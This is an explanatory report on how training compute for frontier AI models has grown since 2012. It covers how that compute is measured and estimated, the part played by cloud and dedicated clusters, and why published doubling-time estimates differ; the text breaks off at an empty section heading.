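# The growth of training compute in frontier AI since 2012 and the part played by cloud infrastructure

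## What is training compute, and whose machines supply it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to produce one artificial intelligence (AI) model. In 2012, training AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the current period of AI research, took five or six days on two graphics cards. The largest models now take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, here the five largest by training compute, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

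A large share of those chips belongs to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent their machines to others over a network. This business is called cloud computing, and it plausibly made the growth in training compute possible. Testing that idea requires a unit for measuring compute and a definition of "cloud", and the definition is harder to settle.

### Training and using a neural network

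Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The weights make up most of a model's parameters, the numbers set during training rather than by hand.

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them with examples. For a language model, an example might be a passage of text, and the task is to predict each next word. In the forward pass, the computer runs the example through the layers and measures how far its answer is from the right one. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error. This method is called backpropagation, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as an application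 of the chain rule from calculus. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, normally after a whole batch of examples. AlexNet's developers went through 1.2 million images 90 times, or about 108 million passes in each direction.

The backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that for each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so one training example takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Training compute grows with both the size of the network and the number of examples, so a developer who doubles both needs about four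 times the compute.

Developers train general-purpose models in stages. Pre-training, the first large pass over broad data, produces a base model. Post-training then refines it, for instance on selected examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Both stages are part of training and use compute. Epoch AI counts the operations needed to train the final version of a model and leaves out earlier trial runs, so a developer's total research compute is larger, sometimes much larger, than the training compute of its released models.

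Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the computer runs only forward passes and does not change the weights. A single answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular service gives a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that inference takes up most AI compute overall, and cited an estimate that it made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud division. The companies that train the largest models divide their compute more evenly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in 2025. A new data centre is thus weak evidence of a new training run, unless its user has said that the chips are for training.

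### Operations, speeds and doubling times

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Epoch AI counts this pair of operations as two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one, so two valid counts for the same model can differ by a factor of two.

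FLOP is an amount of work. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, is a speed. (The spelling "FLOPS" appears for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.) A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and a petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine does if it keeps up that speed for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

Many writers round this to 10^20. To turn FLOP into petaflop/s-days, one divides by 8.64 × 10^19.

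In an example from Epoch AI, a developer uses 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia processor rated at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the example assumes 30% utilisation. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 2,500 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 86,400, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP (about 94 petaflop/s-days).

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, an early and influential analysis of compute growth, put AlexNet's training compute at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, or about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. That threshold equals about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days, more than 200 million times the figure for AlexNet. A machine running at one petaflop/s would need almost 3,200 years to perform that many operations.

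Whole clusters, meaning many AI chips on a fast shared network, are commonly measured in a different unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts Google's TPUv7 as 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second. The unit measures a cluster's theoretical capacity and doesn't show how long anyone ran the chips, or on what.

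Growth rates need one more conversion, since some authors give a yearly factor and others a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after m months it has grown by g^(m/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for m gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32. For fivefold yearly growth, ln 5 is about 1.61, and 8.32 / 1.61 gives 5.2 months. In the other direction, g = 2^(12/d) for a doubling time of d months. A doubling every 3.4 months, the rate that OpenAI found for the years after 2012, means 2^3.53, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. (OpenAI also described the same trend as roughly tenfold a year, which corresponds to 3.6 months. The difference is rounding.)

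| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years, if it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 32-fold |
| 5.2 months | 5-fold | about 10 million-fold |
| 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 40 billion-fold |

The lower two rows look similar in the first column but differ by a factor of about 4,000 in the last. Small differences in estimated doubling time produce large differences in long-term projections, and a doubling time estimated from a short period is a poor guide to growth over a long one.

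The top row is Moore's law, the usual yardstick in this debate. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points and projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, the version people now quote. Moore's law is an observation that became an industry target, and Intel notes that it is "not a scientific law".

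Moore's law concerns components per chip rather than computing speed or AI, but it provides a rough baseline for growth in training compute. A developer who bought the same number of new chips for each training run, spent the same amount of money and ran them for the same number of weeks might expect training compute to grow at roughly this pace. OpenAI found a similar pace in the models it examined from 1959 to 2012, with compute doubling about every two years. Much faster growth needs another explanation, such as more chips per run, longer runs or chips better suited to the task, and the first two cost money.

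### Why developers pay for more

Developers have kept paying for more compute because the results were fairly predictable. OpenAI observed in *AI and Compute* that, within many domains, more compute seemed to lead reliably to better performance. Other researchers later fitted equations, known as scaling laws, to this relationship. With them, a company can estimate roughly how much a larger run will improve a model before paying for it. Epoch AI considers scale the dominant factor in AI progress.

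Data and algorithms matter as well as compute, and some important advances took little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate, less than some image models had used years earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. These methods also require compute, so the size of the first training pass captures less of what developers now pay for.

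### Three kinds of infrastructure

A large training run needs a cluster, which a developer can obtain in several ways. In the public cloud, a provider keeps a shared pool of machines that any customer can rent by the hour. One current customer is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, who is known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported that the company had chosen Google's cloud, and a new generation of Nvidia chips there, to build its systems. Google offers its cloud to the general public, although a negotiated deal for particular chips differs somewhat from hourly rental.

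A dedicated rented cluster also belongs to a cloud company, but the company builds or reserves it for one customer under a long contract. The clearest case is the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and filled with its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 of these chips were in place at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user. Contracts for this sort of capacity can run for years, and the research firm SemiAnalysis calls five years typical. The customer does not own the hardware, but it also cannot give up part of the capacity at short notice.

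In-house infrastructure belongs to the developer or its parent company. One example is Colossus 2, near Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, at an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX owns it, and SpaceX's AI laboratory, formerly xAI, trains models there. SpaceX has also begun to rent part of the site to others, so the site is not used entirely in-house.

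Its older neighbour, Colossus 1, changed category altogether. It served xAI until May 2026, when Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of its capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported, carried on at Colossus 2. The building and the chips were the same before and after. What changed was the relation between owner and user, and that relation is all that separates a dedicated rented cluster from an in-house one. (Anthropic said that the new capacity would serve its paying subscribers, so this was, at least at first, a deal about inference.)

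The word "cloud" can cover all of these. In *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, Mell and Grance (2011) wrote what became a standard definition for the US government's standards institute. It centres on a shared pool of computing resources that customers can take up and release quickly, with little effort, and whose use the provider meters. This describes the public cloud well but fits Project Rainier poorly. Mell and Grance also recognise a "private cloud", which is for the exclusive use of a single organisation. Either that organisation or a third party may own it, and it may be on the organisation's premises or elsewhere. By this definition, a dedicated rented cluster can count as a private cloud, and so can a company's own data centre if several of its divisions share the machines.

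Whether Anthropic trains its models in the cloud depends on what "cloud" means. If it means hourly rental from a pool open to everyone, a campus like Rainier does not count. If it means machines that a cloud company owns, the answer is yes, because cloud companies own virtually all the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is harder to classify. It mostly uses Google's chips, and Google also runs one of the three largest public clouds, so the same fleet serves as in-house infrastructure for DeepMind and rented infrastructure for cloud customers.

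Ownership figures do not show the cloud's share of AI compute either. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, and both Meta and Google use many of their chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see.

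## How is the compute behind a model estimated?

When a developer publishes the training compute of a model, Epoch AI enters the figure in its database of AI models. Most developers do not publish one, so researchers estimate it from other details. They can count the operations if they know the model's design and the amount of data it processed. They can also calculate how many operations the developer's chips would have performed if they know which chips it used and for how long. Without either set of details, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know.

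### Counting the operations

A forward pass takes two FLOP per connection, one multiplication and one addition, and the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes over the data

OpenAI worked through AlexNet this way in the 2018 appendix to *AI and Compute*. One image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds in the forward pass, and the developers went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

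2 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it started from a less rounded figure than 0.75 billion.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of parameters can replace the number of connections:

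training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In this formula, a token counts once for each time the model processes it. The formula is convenient because developers often publish both numbers, but a model does not always have as many parameters as connections. Image networks such as AlexNet apply the same weights at many places in a picture, so one parameter stands for many connections. Language models have more parameters than connections because they turn each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table. The table's entries are parameters, but the lookup takes no arithmetic.

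The short formula overestimates the training compute of the original 2017 transformer, a small model with about 62 million of its 213 million parameters in lookup tables. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, which the formula converts to 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. A layer-by-layer count in *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's database documentation, gives 7.0 × 10^18, and OpenAI's figure of 0.089 petaflop/s-days equals 7.7 × 10^18. The formula is much more accurate for the largest models, where lookup tables hold about one per cent of the parameters or less.

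### Chips, time and utilisation

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × rated speed × utilisation

AlexNet's two graphics cards were Nvidia GTX 580s, each rated at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI took the training time as 5.5 days and assumed 33% utilisation:

2 × 5.5 × 86,400 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The hardware estimate is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% more than the operation count. The two results agree because they describe the same run and OpenAI had to guess only one important number, the utilisation, which it put at 33%. The operation count implies that the cards ran at about 31% of their rated speed. If they had run at only 15%, the hardware estimate would have been about twice the operation count. The match is good evidence that 33% was the right guess for AlexNet, but weaker evidence that it is right for other models.

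OpenAI also calculated compute both ways for several other models. The two results were usually close, though for a large automated search for better network designs they were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI later compared the two methods on a few models and found that their estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%. For runs of this kind, Epoch AI has collected reports as low as 25%, for OpenAI's GPT-3, and as high as 62%, for GSPMD, software with which Google trained its LaMDA model at 56.5%. One estimate in the same collection puts it at 10% when nobody tries hard to optimise the run. A guess of 35% or 40% should therefore be within a factor of two for a carefully engineered run at a big company, and could be much too high for a small academic one. This is the main reason why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has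 the details to do so. (Software tools called profilers can also count operations while a model runs, but Epoch AI found that none of those it tried could do this reliably for training.)

### One close match and one bad one

Meta documented its largest Llama 3.1 model unusually well. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's Llama Team gave the model's size as 405 billion parameters and its pre-training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula yields:

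6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta published the same total and enough about the hardware to check it. Meta's description of the model, which Microsoft reproduces in *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives a training time of 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, summed across all chips. The Llama Team reported 38–43% utilisation.

A chip's rated speed depends on the number format it uses, so the estimate has to use the right one. The H100-equivalent is based on the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, Nvidia rates the chip at 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Meta's utilisation is a share of the 16-bit speed, so multiplying it by the 8-bit speed would double the estimate. With the 16-bit speed, the hardware method gives between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 10–25% above the published total.

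Part of that gap arises because the short formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the passage. Nvidia's fuller count is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens, and at that rate the whole run would take 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Lost time may account for some of the rest. Faulty chips alone interrupted the run 148 times, and chips waiting for a restart may still count toward the total chip-hours.

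The estimate worked less well for ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to predict the pixels of a picture one after another. This is the model in Epoch AI's example of 2,500 chip-days and 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The chip-days figure comes from OpenAI's blog post *Image GPT*, which gives neither the number format nor the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because large companies normally used them by 2020. It chose 30% utilisation, at the low end of its usual range, because the V100 reaches its full 16-bit speed only with certain network designs.

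Compute can also be estimated by counting operations. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues report training a 1.36-billion-parameter model for a million steps, with 128 images per step. They shrank each image to 1,024 pixels in one version and 2,304 in another, and treated each pixel as a token. The short formula gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the smaller images and 2.4 × 10^21 for the larger. The hardware estimate is between three and eight times higher.

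Both figures can be right only if the V100s ran at 4–9% of their rated 16-bit speed, which could happen if the developers used slower 32-bit arithmetic. The 2,500 chip-days may also cover more than one run, or may have been converted from other hardware, since the paper mentions 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. In any of these cases, the operation count looks like the better estimate, and the example shows that the hardware method can depend heavily on details that a developer leaves out.

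### Working back from test scores

Developers of many leading commercial models disclose neither the parameter count nor the chip-hours. When Epoch AI listed every model it could find above 10^25 FLOP, it therefore estimated the compute of some models from their results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

Epoch AI first collected the scores of models with known compute on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For each benchmark, it plotted scores against training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, which flattens as scores approach the maximum. It then used each curve to estimate a model's undisclosed compute from its score, and took the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks. For example, it estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

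Compute estimates based on test scores are less reliable for the best models, because their scores fall where the curve flattens near the top. On a standard S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, going from 95% to 97% takes a larger multiple of compute than going from 50% to 60%. A small difference in how a company ran a test can therefore change the estimate substantially.

To test the procedure, Epoch AI took each model whose compute was known, hid that figure, and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the procedure gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, fairly close to the true 3.8 × 10^25. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

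DeepSeek-V2 may have been better designed than the models used to fit the curve. Algorithms improve, so a newer model can reach a given score with less compute, and a curve fitted to older models will then overestimate the compute it used. Epoch AI reduced this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and the method would probably have overestimated its compute.

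Using these estimates to test whether more compute leads to higher scores would also be circular. Epoch AI assumed that it does when estimating GPT-4o's compute, so the model will lie close to the curve however much compute OpenAI actually used. A few dozen such points would make the relationship look stronger than the evidence warrants. Epoch AI warns about this in its documentation and records the method behind each estimate so that users can filter these models out. The same caution makes sense for growth rates, because the effect of better algorithms could be mistaken for extra compute.

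### What the total includes

Several conventions affect the estimate, and the one with the largest effect concerns mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so Epoch AI counts only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the same rule in its table of compute estimates. One entry is Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. With 17 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times as much, and wrongly suggest that Trinity Large took more compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

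The count ignores numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although it needs less circuitry and memory. For some older models, Epoch AI also counts operations on whole numbers. This keeps the unit simple, but it means that some of the growth in training compute reflects a shift to lower-precision operations. A developer who moved a training run on H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could perform up to twice as many FLOP in the same time.

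Epoch AI's database has a separate column for the compute used in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data. The documentation is not quite consistent about whether the main compute figure also includes fine-tuning. *Estimation* describes the main figure as covering pre-training, including that of any existing model the developer built on, with fine-tuning recorded separately. *Records*, which defines each column, describes the main figure as pre-training plus fine-tuning. The fine-tuning column has entries for only 260 of 3,731 models.

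### Which models are in the database

The database began as the data behind a research paper and now covers AI models of all kinds. To get in, a model must have a learning component, its developers must actually have trained it, and reliable documents must show that it exists. Most published trends use a smaller set, the notable models, of which there are 1,128. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

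- more than 5,000 academic citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical importance

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their discretion. The citation threshold used to be lower, at 1,000 in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, and the database's public page, *AI Models*, still gives that number.

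These rules suit a history of important models better than a statistical sample. An expensive training run is enough to qualify, so a model can be notable purely for using a lot of compute, while a cheap model needs citations, users or a record score. When a family of models comes in several sizes, Epoch AI also prefers to list the one that used the most compute. The average notable model is therefore larger than the average model, and a trend among notable models is not necessarily a trend in AI research generally.

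The database's coverage also varies over time. It has 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards, 131 from 2010 to 2018, and only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention. Only 38% of entries give training compute, and only 2%, or 63 models, give utilisation. The definition of the frontier also differs between pages. *Records* defines it as the five largest models by training compute at the time of release, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) as the ten largest.

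### How far off an estimate can be

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry. According to its *Changelog*, each label has, since June 2024, stood for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An entry is "Confident" if the developer published the figures, or if the only assumption is an ordinary one such as 30–50% utilisation. It is "Likely" if there is a larger gap in the published information. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one V100 GPU. Its developers did not report the number format, which could change the result fourfold. An entry is "Speculative" if the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished numbers.

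GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate. OpenAI's technical report withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety, in a passage that the reference page *GPT-4* reproduces. Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run, which Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put at 90 to 100 days. Its estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The width of the possible error depends on the label:

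| Label | True value should lie | Range for GPT-4, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | within 10 times | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | within about 31 times | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 |

The range in the bottom row is so wide that neither end is believable. Its lower end is less than the compute of Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model that took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its upper end is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which came out two years after GPT-4. To reach 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 95 days, OpenAI would have needed the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, about twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The labels are rough categories, and other evidence can narrow the ranges. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI labels the GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision", one step better than "Speculative"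 on that list. But even the narrowest range in the table leaves open whether GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

The methods can also give conflicting results when the developer does not disclose a model's compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is on the same list at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, among models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. For a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At 16-bit speed and 30–50% utilisation, those ranges imply between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the lowest value is well above the benchmark figure. The hardware evidence seems more direct, since it came partly from satellite images of the data centre, but its highest estimate is almost eight times its lowest.

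An error of a factor of three is minor against a billionfold increase since 2012, but it matters more when measuring growth over a short period. If compute truly grew fivefold a year and the estimate for the last model in a series is three times the true value, comparing only the first and last models gives a growth rate of 5.6-fold a year over ten years. Over two years, the same error gives 8.7-fold a year.

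Reinforcement learning has made the training compute of the newest models even harder to estimate. In pre-training, every token gets one forward and one backward pass, and the factor of 6 covers both. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write answers, which takes forward passes, and the developer may discard many of those answers. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length to each question and trains only on the best. Writing takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the ten answers take 20 for every token kept, and training on the kept token takes another 6. Applying the usual formula to only the kept tokens would count 6 of the 26 FLOP per parameter, or less than a quarter of the work.

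According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, so even a fourfold error in the post-training estimate changed the total by only a few per cent. That began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. If post-training takes as much compute as pre-training, an estimate that leaves it out is half the true total.

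Benchmark scores cannot show how much compute was used to train a reasoning model, because such models also use extra compute when they answer, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Epoch AI gave no specific estimate for OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, concluding only that their training compute probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, since OpenAI had the chips for it and had likely built both models on one at least as capable as GPT-4o.

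## How fast did training compute grow between 2012 and 2022?

Training compute for well-known AI models doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2022. Later models have fit that estimate best, but for several years people quoted OpenAI's 2018 figure of 3.4 months. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov looked at the largest models since 2017 and found a doubling time of more than two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found doubling times of 5.7 months for most models and 9.9 months for a group of very large ones. These studies estimated compute in much the same way and shared many of the same models, but differed mainly in which models they included and the period they covered.

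### A steep climb and an apparent stall

OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, in May 2018. Its chart shows the training compute of 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. They plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, and calculated the doubling time from the slope of the best-fit line. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which copied the post a day after it appeared, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 months in the caption. OpenAI's current version gives 3.4 months.

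The post's best-known figure is the 300,000-fold growth in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is 18.2 doublings in the 61 months between September 2012 and October 2017, or one every 3.4 months. OpenAI calculated that Moore's law would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

OpenAI aimed for compute estimates accurate to within a factor of two to three. Even if its estimate for AlphaGo Zero were three times too high, the doubling time would be only slightly longer, at 3.7 months.

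OpenAI put the growth down mainly to researchers using more chips at once, and divided the period by the number of graphics processors (GPUs) in a typical large result:

| Period | Typical hardware | Training compute, in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | 1–8 GPUs, each rated at 1–2 trillion FLOP/s | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10–100 GPUs, each rated at 5–10 trillion FLOP/s | 0.1–10 |
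| 2016 to 2017 | larger groups of GPUs, or Google's TPU chips | up to about 1,700 (AlphaGo Zero) |

Before 2012, few researchers trained neural networks on GPUs. Between 2014 and 2016, training compute was limited because splitting each batch of examples among more chips brought less and less benefit. Much larger batches, automated searches that train thousands of candidate networks in parallel, and faster connections between chips then raised that limit, at least for some applications.

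In 2019 OpenAI added an addendum on older systems, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten papers in it. The two-year doubling time before 2012 comes from this addendum, whose estimates are rougher and were meant only to get the order of magnitude right. OpenAI also found little trace of the "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest dried up. Compute per model grew at about the pace of computer hardware throughout.

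Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's 15 and argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI's post. Sevilla and colleagues report Lyzhov's finding that OpenAI's GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months would have brought growth of about 550-fold in the 31 months between them. The likely error in either estimate is larger than a factor of 1.5, so GPT-3 may have taken less compute than AlphaGo Zero, but no plausible error would explain the shortfall from 550. Similarly, Lohn and Musser (2022) write in *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University report with the same title as OpenAI's post, that one of the largest models of 2020 took 600,000 times as much compute as the landmark model of 2012, only twice OpenAI's factor for AlphaGo Zero.

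### A larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to early 2022. They chose them using an early version of Epoch AI's rules for notable models, which had a lower threshold of 1,000 citations and no condition on training cost. For systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to gather citations, they relied on their own judgement. They left out a handful of models with unusually low compute, often from new areas such as poker.

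Like OpenAI, they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. To estimate the uncertainty in these fits, they resampled their models at random 1,000 times, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two and refitting the line. The intervals below contain 95% of the results.

| Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
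| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months | 2.3-fold |

(Elsewhere the paper has a narrower interval for regular-scale models, 5.1–6.2 months, from a slightly larger group of 77.)

The result for the years before 2010 agrees with OpenAI's addendum. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" starts the fast period in 2010 instead of 2012 because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs before AlexNet, some of them as early as 2006. The choice makes almost no difference to the doubling time, which is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012 when all models are included.

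Growth was similar in the two largest fields, with a doubling time of 6.0 months for vision models and 4.8 months for language models. Game-playing systems had no clear trend. The central estimate of their doubling time is 4.5 months, but the interval runs from 35.5 months to minus 4.1, where a negative value means that compute was shrinking. This is a problem for OpenAI's result, because the three most recent systems on its chart all play games.

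### How one program could produce both 3.4 months and two years

The extra models do not explain the gap between the doubling times of 5.7 and 3.4 months. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they had 31 systems and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. The interval was 2.8–6.2 months, which includes both 3.4 and 5.7. Even with twice as many systems as OpenAI had, five years of data were not enough to distinguish growth of about elevenfold a year from growth of about fourfold.

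The choice of period matters more. Compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, and every 4.5 months from AlphaZero to February 2022. Yet it doubled only every 5.7 months over the two periods together, which is slower than in either one.

This is possible because the two fitted lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one begins that month at about 5 × 10^19, one-twentieth as much. Since training runs did not actually shrink that much in a month, the gap probably arose because a few enormous systems pulled up the end of the earlier line, while the later sample, with twice as many models, included many more of ordinary size.

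The most enormous of these were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. OpenAI's factor of 300,000 puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest figure that OpenAI worked through in its appendix was 79 petaflop/s-days, for Google's translation system of 2016, and most of that came from a guess. The published experiment accounts for about 2.5. OpenAI assumed that the version Google put into service took between 10 and 100 times as much compute, and multiplied by 32, the geometric mean. The upper end of the chart therefore depended heavily on a few unusual points. (The lower end had one too: DQN, a program from 2013 that played Atari games, took about 200 times less compute than AlexNet.)

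A fitted line is most sensitive to points near its ends. An unusually high point near the end makes growth look faster, and one near the beginning makes it look slower. AlphaGo Zero came near the end of OpenAI's series and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison, so it explains much of both the 3.4-month and the two-year figures.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, a 2024 update with more than three times as many estimates, also concluded that the two AlphaGo models "single-handedly warp the trend" by making growth look faster before their release and slower after it. They are also poor examples of ordinary training, since most of their compute went into playing simulated games to generate data. Excluding them raises the estimated growth in training compute for the largest models since 2018 from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

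Sevilla and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2022, when they looked only at models that set a new compute record. For record-setters from 2016 to 2022, a straight line accounted for 66% of the variation with the two AlphaGo models included and 93% without them. Excluding them changed the doubling time only from 8.5 months to 7.5 in the paper's table, although the text gives a doubling time of one year with them included. They advise against fitting trends to record-setters because outliers can easily dominate the results.

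### One trend or two?

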